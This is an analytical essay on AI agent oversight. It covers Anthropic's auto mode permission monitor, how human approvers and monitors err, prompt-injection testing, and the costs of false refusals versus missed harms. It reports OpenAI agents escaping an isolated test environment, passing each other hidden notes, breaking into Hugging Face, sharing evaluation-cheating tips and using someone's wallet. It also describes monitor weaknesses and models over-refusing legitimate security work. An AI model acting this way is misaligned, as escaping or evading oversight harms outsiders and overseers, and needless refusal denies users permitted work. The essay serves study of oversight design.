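Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company and giving them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

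The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated monitor, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their judgment to the monitor's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because they approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

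Approval from users like these is weak evidence that an action is safe. Suppose 1% of branch deletions are harmful, and users approve 97% of the harmless ones and 86% of the harmful ones. An approved deletion would still have about a 0.9% chance of being harmful, which is above the 0.5% threshold calculated earlier for branch deletions.

The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, so a programmer protecting a company's customer database might read more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

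The most important gap is that Anthropic gives no false-refusal rate for the same sessions. Each session had one planted command, so an overseer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test, but that test used different actions and an earlier version of the monitor. It therefore doesn't show that one system can achieve both that low rate and the score from the planted-command sessions.

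### Other evidence on approval

Independent surveys, which rely on self-reports, also suggest that prompts get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone can check every line of an agent's code and still miss a command that deletes data, because the deletion may leave no trace in the code.

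Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

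In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Most said they checked more carefully when the request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

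Psychologists have seen the same behavior with other machines. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (habituation), and they tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking (automation bias). Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training does not prevent it.

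People did much better in a study with fewer and simpler requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 everyday actions, such as spending money or sending messages, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through 40% of those seven, while testers in Anthropic's experiment let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants probably stayed alert because more than a third of the requests were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single bad prompt among many routine ones. An automated reviewer in Yan's study did no better than the people, letting through about 46%.

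Reducing the number of prompts did not help by itself. Another group in the same study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. But 60% of the overreaching actions went through, and participants had approved nine out of ten of those when asked.

### How auto mode decides

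New interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that the user or the user's company has set. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action through. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
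2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, on the grounds that programmers keep a history of these files and can review the changes later.
4. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Its quick filter and its slower second look, which takes place only if the filter flags the action, use the same model and the same information.
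5. If the monitor still blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer way. Repeated blocks return the decision to the user.

The monitor's own rules have an order of priority, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation.

| Rule | Example | What can overturn a block |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Sending code or passwords to an outside service | Nothing, unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally |
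| Soft deny | Deleting branches on a shared server | A listed exception, or an instruction that describes the exact action |
| No matching rule | Running the project's own tests | The monitor doesn't block it |

The default depends on the type of action. Reading and editing project files is allowed by default, and so is any action that matches no rule. A soft-deny rule puts the burden of proof on the agent's side, and a general request from the user isn't enough to meet it. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. No evidence can overcome a hard-deny rule while auto mode is on, which makes it what lawyers call a conclusive presumption rather than a burden of proof.

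If the monitor fails to return an answer, Claude Code blocks the action, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default.

Anthropic has changed some of the default rules. The first version blocked an agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch. The current rules allow this within the project the agent is working on, although the monitor still checks the changes for problems such as exposed passwords. A user who wants to approve such changes personally now has to write an ask rule.

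Agents can also give work to other agents. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from a user, so its actions look authorized even when the user did not authorize them. To prevent this, the monitor checks the instruction when the first agent issues it. It also checks the second agent's actions at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

### Why the monitor ignores the agent's explanations

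Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that a persuasive agent can't sway it. The monitor doesn't see the results of the agent's commands either, which keeps out hostile instructions planted in files or web pages. A separate filter looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic also tested showing the monitor more or less of the record. When the monitor could also read the agent's explanations and results, it did worse on cases where agents had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence over the decision. When the monitor saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

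The drawback is that the agent can't submit evidence in its favor. For example, before deleting a branch, the agent may have run a command that listed it among the branches colleagues had already merged into the main code. The monitor sees the command but not the list, so it can't even tell whether the agent took the branch's name from the list or made it up.

Anthropic has since given the monitor some facts that don't come from the agent. For example, before the agent runs a command that could throw away a programmer's unsaved changes, the monitor now receives the project's current status from the version-control system. This gives the monitor useful evidence without letting the agent choose how to present it.

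### How often the monitor is wrong

Anthropic also measured how often the first version of the monitor missed artificial attempts to send out confidential data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With the full system's error rates, a branch deletion that had a 1% chance of being harmful has about a 0.17% chance once the monitor allows it. That is well below the 0.5% threshold, so the monitor's approval is much stronger evidence than the testers'.

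However, the 17% is based on only nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The monitor may be worse at catching those.

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. The experiment with testers suggests that few people are that careful.

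Outside companies have tested the monitor against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used the results to improve the monitor, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so the 7% does not predict the miss rate in ordinary use.

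Trajectory Labs, another testing company, hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The benefit of a monitor was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% when its coding tool, Codex, reviewed its actions automatically.

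### Mistaking related consent for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one.

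The same could happen with the branch deletion. Suppose the user approves deleting one branch on the shared server, and an hour later says "clean up old branches". The agent then tries to delete 40 more. The monitor may accept the request and the earlier approval as permission, because both are about deleting branches. But the request doesn't mention the shared server, and the user approved deleting only one branch there.

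This is an error about the standard of proof. The monitor correctly requires evidence of permission, but accepts evidence that is merely relevant. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### A test made of ambiguous requests

Anthropic gives deleting remote branches as an example of what auto mode blocks, but in an independent test auto mode usually allowed it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named a single target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. Of the 253 actions the agent attempted that changed something, 142 affected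 things it was not allowed to change.

| Test | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the monitor reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, branch deletions | 77.3% (17 of 22) | 20% (2 of 10) |

Part of the difference comes from file edits. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check by the monitor. That is reasonable for source code, but in this test some of the files controlled the jobs and stored data. Leaving out the edits lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 70.3%.

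The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with similar names. They describe their result as a stress test and say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's cases came from real work and were probably more obvious, since somebody had noticed each of them.

The monitor still did poorly on this test, blocking 31.9% of permitted actions and 29.7% of forbidden ones. Its decisions on these tasks therefore gave the user no useful information about whether an action was allowed. A deletion with a 1% chance of being harmful would still have about a 1% chance after the monitor approved it. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

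### Rules that nobody had stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found another reason for the high miss rate. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose monitors missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

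This only partly excuses the monitors. Under Anthropic's own principle, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorized, so the agent shouldn't delete a colleague's files if the user didn't mention them. But a vague request may not identify the files the agent is allowed to delete either, so a monitor that applied the principle strictly would often have to block those deletions too.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to each request and had the monitors judge the same actions again. One added rule allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a certain user and project.

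| Monitor | Forbidden actions missed: original request | Forbidden actions missed: rules stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a threshold can't achieve. The figures for Claude Code are based on only 24 forbidden actions, and its monitor's results on them varied. With the original requests, it missed 13 of the 24 on one occasion, 10 on another and 16 on a third.

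Stating the rules helped the agents even more than the monitors. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules included, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 to 54 of each agent's 128 tasks had ended with forbidden changes. But the added rules came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would forget some of them, and the study did not measure how much protection incomplete rules give.

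In the study, seeing the results of earlier commands helped monitors only when the rules were stated. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions under a common procedure. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of the forbidden actions without the results and 62% with them. With the rules stated, they missed 9% without the results and 2% with them. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a monitor that knows the agent is allowed to cancel only Alex's jobs may need the earlier results to find out whose job it is.

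A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the usual model in Claude Code's monitor, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But Opus had refused all 197 requests for a second look, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On another set of tasks, the monitor wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23 with the usual model.

Codex's monitor made a different kind of error. It rates how well the user has authorized an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. The user had already ruled these actions out, so the monitor should not have treated them as doubtful cases, where limited damage is normally a good reason to approve.

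### Written rules and enforced rules

Many developers already write rules for their agents in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads as instructions. Such a file might tell the agent to ask before deleting data or never to reveal a password. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 of these files from public projects and found about 870 security rules. Only 4.4% to 16% of the rules, depending on how strictly a match was defined, had a matching built-in setting that would enforce the whole rule without extra programming.

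A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials", one of the rules in the files, because it only has to recognize one command. Claude Code's built-in controls cannot enforce another, "never commit secrets or tokens", because they check commands and file locations, not what a file contains. Rules about who must approve an action are also hard to enforce, since the software may have no way to check whether the right person has agreed. Rules with and without an available control look the same in the file, and developers get no warning about which are which.

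The study measured whether a control existed, not whether the developers had switched it on or protected their projects in some other way. It also missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Most of the projects were recent and little known.

A rule without a matching control can still have some effect. In auto mode, the monitor also reads CLAUDE.md, so an instruction there never to force-push influences both the agent and the monitor. But both are language models, and either can misinterpret the rule. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the monitor sees the action and which the monitor can't override.

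Enforced rules are also less precise than written ones. A user might write "never delete a shared branch that a colleague still needs", but no built-in control can determine whether a colleague needs a branch. A deny rule could stop the agent from deleting any branch on the shared server, including the ones the user wants gone. An ask rule would require the user to approve each deletion. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but an ask rule only makes the prompt appear and can't ensure that anyone reads it.

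## What do false refusals cost, and what do missed harms cost?

Auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, has a quick, strict filter and a slower second check that allows most of what the filter flags. Using the filter alone would prevent some additional harm but cause many more false refusals. The error rates show how many extra false refusals there would be for each additional harm prevented.

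If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at the rates Anthropic measured, the filter alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. With the second look, the monitor would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. Using the filter alone therefore adds about 809 false refusals and prevents about one more harm, which is worthwhile only if a missed harm is worse than roughly 780 false refusals.

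| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Extra false refusals | Extra harms prevented | False refusals per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 0.1 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 809 | 1.04 | 780 |
| 100 | 802 | 10.4 | 77 |

Whether 780 false refusals are too many depends on how much time each one takes. Anthropic says that a false refusal usually leads to a single retry. If a retry takes ten seconds, 780 of them take a little over two hours. The strict filter would then be worth using even if the only damage from a missed harm were the 200 minutes a colleague might spend rebuilding deleted branches. If each false refusal takes a minute of the user's time instead, 780 of them take 13 hours, and the filter alone is too strict for harms of that size.

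False refusals also become more disruptive as they accumulate, because auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. That would happen after about 235 harmless actions at the filter's false-positive rate, or about 5,000 with the second look.

These figures are rough. The two error rates come from different datasets, and the 17% rate is based on 52 cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The gap between the two designs comes from only about five cases that the filter caught and the second look released. If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, preventing one more harm could plausibly require anywhere from 400 to 1,900 false refusals.

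### Delay and switching protection off

An agent that needs permission at night may have to wait until morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent in auto mode at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

Vorwerck's article is on Anthropic's site, and the broader productivity figures also come from the company. Anthropic reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. It also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But people who chose auto mode may already have been relying more heavily on agents, and the number of pull requests doesn't show how useful they were. Both figures mostly concern what is lost by asking for permission, not by wrongly refusing it.

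The software company Gusto found that auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. However, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false refusal. Mistakes alone could therefore explain Gusto's figure, and finding out whether they do would require checking what the monitor blocked.

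People who find a safeguard annoying may switch it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Those users were avoiding prompts, but a monitor that blocks too much could have the same effect. The strict filter misses 6.6% of dangerous actions, and the more lenient full system misses 17%. Suppose everyone would keep the full system, but some users would switch off the strict filter and have no other protection. If more than about 11% of users switched it off, more dangerous actions would get through than if the company had chosen the full system.

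### Defenders whom the safeguards block

People who defend computer systems have to ask about attacks, often in the same words an attacker would use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a national competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

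The models refused urgent work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

In the competition, students who said they were authorized were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). Their requests might have been riskier to begin with, but when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused ones to remove the claim of authorization, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. A bare claim of authorization is weak evidence, so it should barely change the judgment. It should count against the user only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. Students who tried to meet the burden of proof this way often did worse than if they had said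 nothing.

All three rates date from 2024, so they don't describe current models. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so some of the students got at least a partial answer.

Complaints about newer models are common but harder to measure. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for verified access, but objected to the waiting time, identity check and data-retention rules.

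Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, reports that the engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows security research on systems the user owns, so Claude's refusal looks like a false one under the company's own rules. This is one person's account, and it doesn't identify the Claude model involved. The post received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, which shows that many readers sympathized but not how often such refusals happen.

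According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), even verified researchers complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. The head of one security firm said that such policies push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese open models. Confidentiality is another reason to switch. The security company Crowdfense uses models on its own machines to look for flaws, partly because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and it doesn't want the details to leave its network.

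When a legitimate user moves to an open model after a refusal, the refusal has wasted the user's time and prevented no harm. The company also can no longer check that user's later requests for misuse.

### Serious harm in coding sessions

Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database.

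Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is evidence that asking a person about every action doesn't prevent serious harm, and it fits the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

The comparison doesn't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions. It could also mislead if the safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other. If they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

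### The OpenAI break-ins

The best-documented missed harms of 2026 came from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents could install software through an internal service. In May, during training, agents had begun using that service to leave each other notes and reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the security response in July didn't know about the notes.

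That response began after the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had found another way out. Looking for solutions to their test, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used previously unknown software flaws, along with passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally made public. OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

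The agents took some private data and many access credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets.

OpenAI's research was also set back. The company paused some training to improve security, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August. It described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Much of the work it stopped was probably harmless, so one missed harm led to many false refusals.

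OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. This is a good reason to disable refusals during a test, but monitoring the agents without intervening would not have distorted the result. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agents to continue.

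Hugging Face encountered false refusals during the same incident. Its staff needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands, to work out what the agents had done. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests. They then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what Hugging Face says would usually take days.

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says that the switch delayed the response and that most organizations could not have switched so quickly. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. Hugging Face gives similar advice but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for security work.

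Other outsiders were affected too. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a separate case, agents turned an outside wiki into a message board for tips on cheating in evaluations. Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) describes a break-in that OpenAI didn't know about for months.

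### Why missed harms are harder to count

Anthropic could easily collect 10,000 harmless actions, because its employees produce them every day. The 0.4% false-positive rate is therefore fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Estimating the 17% miss rate to within 3 percentage points would take about 600 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, Anthropic would have to search through about 600,000 real actions to find that many.

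Artificial attacks are easier to collect than real ones. But the monitor missed a much smaller share of Anthropic's artificial data leaks than of its real cases, so results on one kind may not apply to the other.

Blocking an action also prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. If the monitor stops an agent from deleting 40 branches, nobody finds out whether a colleague would have lost work. A reviewer can judge whether the block was reasonable, but has no outcome to check that judgment against. Running some blocked commands on a disposable copy of the system would give better evidence, although it wouldn't show whether the user wanted the branches deleted.

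Harms may take months to come to light. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on the company's disclosure page, most of them from May or June. The four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, including one in which an agent used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to make a payment. OpenAI didn't know about three of the four until August or September, so a count at the end of July would have missed them.

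Some evaluations also fail to count false refusals. Campbell and colleagues point out that tests of harmful compliance treat every refusal as a success. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found a similar problem in tests for bias. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans, such as whether to rent a room to someone with a mental illness. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

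Bias tests often discard refusals before scoring, so they miss this difference. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and scored them with seven methods. The methods that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly scored refusals as unbiased. One method had rated answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as answers about Americans, and including the refusals lowered that ratio to 1.95.

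For example, suppose a model refuses 20 of 60 prompts about one group and 40 of 60 about another, and half of the answers it does give about each group are biased. That leaves 20 biased answers about the first group and 10 about the second. If refusals count as unbiased answers, the bias rates are 33% and 17%, so the second group appears to get better treatment even though the model refuses twice as many prompts about it.

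One scoring method seemed to detect the difference in refusals, but only because its list of offensive terms included "can", which it found in "I can't". Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias in the answers. All the refusals came from one model, so the study doesn't show how common such differences are. However common they are, a method that looks at one answer at a time can't compare how often a model refuses each group.

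### Who pays for each error

The party that chooses the threshold often doesn't pay for all of its mistakes.

| Decision | Who sets the threshold | Who mainly pays for false refusals | Who mainly pays for missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic, with some control for users | Users | Users and people who share their systems |
| Filter on cybersecurity requests | AI company | Defenders and researchers | Victims of attacks |
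| OpenAI's internal tests | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and the outsiders its agents attacked |
| Drug approval | Regulator | Patients who go without a good drug, and its maker | Patients who take a bad drug |

The overseer should block the branch deletion when the probability of harm is above 0.5%. If it bore the full loss from every false refusal but only a tenth of the loss from each missed harm, it would minimize its own losses by blocking only above 4.8%. OpenAI had a similar incentive in its tests, since it lost research time whenever it stopped an agent but shared the damage from a break-in with others.

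A company that filters requests from the public may have the opposite incentive. It could face a scandal if its model helped with a serious attack, but it loses little by annoying one security engineer. Competition limits this incentive because customers can leave, as the engineer who switched to GLM did within a single project.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes making AI companies pay for more of the harm to outsiders. In most American injury cases, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless. For unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, the law imposes strict liability, which means the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could both be strictly liable.

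The victim would then no longer have to prove what a reasonable AI company would have done, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. But Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that risk physical harm, not data theft or financial loss. The victim would also still need to know who was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it first disclosed the break-in. And if companies paid for every missed harm but not for false refusals, they might make their AIs refuse too much.

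Companies also control much of the evidence about missed harms. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's admission that it was "past time" to define when and how it reports incidents of misaligned behavior. OpenAI had previously treated such behavior mainly as a research topic and described it in scientific publications. Outsiders can't compare the costs of false refusals and missed harms if companies don't disclose the harms.

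### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators face the same two errors, and researchers have estimated the harm each one does. Regulators usually require that an ineffective drug have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a clinical trial by luck. A stricter standard keeps out more ineffective drugs but also rejects more effective ones, unless the trial is larger and patients wait longer.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on the burden of each disease in the United States to calculate which drug approval standard would do the least harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, it finds that this standard would give an ineffective drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, the chance would be 1.2% to 1.5%, lower than usual because the standard would be stricter.

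The difference comes from what patients stand to lose. Most people with advanced pancreatic cancer die soon whatever the regulator does, so missing a drug that works is much worse for them than trying one that doesn't. People with prostate cancer usually live much longer, and an ineffective drug with side effects could do them more harm than their disease would in the same period. An earlier version of the work, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best figures for cirrhosis of the liver and one type of heart disease in between, at 16.6% and 8.1%.

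These results depend on assumptions about how many tested drugs work and how harmful the others are. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume, as a worst case, that every ineffective drug has side effects. If fewer did, the best standards would be more lenient.

Their method can also work backwards, from a regulator's standard to the costs that would justify it. By the same reasoning, if 10 in 10,000 actions in auto mode are dangerous, Anthropic's choice to add the second look makes sense only if a missed harm costs less than about 780 false refusals. Anthropic may not have thought about it in these terms, but a company that stated its estimates of the two costs would make its choice easier to criticize.

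FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece, argues that the FDA has a reason to be stricter than is good for patients, because the public rarely blames it for deaths that a rejected drug would have prevented. AI companies can face public blame for both false refusals and missed harms.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A drug trial gives the treatment to some patients and not to others, so researchers can observe both outcomes. A drug also can't recognize that it is in a trial or look for a way around the rules. Most people at risk from a bad drug have agreed to take it, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

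Proposing a drug is also expensive. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) analyzes how trial costs and the profits from approval affect which drugs companies submit. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, the expected revenue is $25 million, so the company wouldn't pay for the trial. With a 25% chance, the expected revenue is $250 million, and the company would go ahead. A more lenient standard could therefore lead companies to submit worse drugs, which matters when applying the results for pancreatic cancer.

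A blocked agent can usually try again with little effort. If each attempt at a forbidden action had an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, an agent that tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An overseer therefore needs a limit on repeated attempts as well as a threshold for judging each one.

Finally, the drug calculations use records of how many people have each disease and how badly it affects them. Software companies could collect similar records of lost work and failed systems, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.
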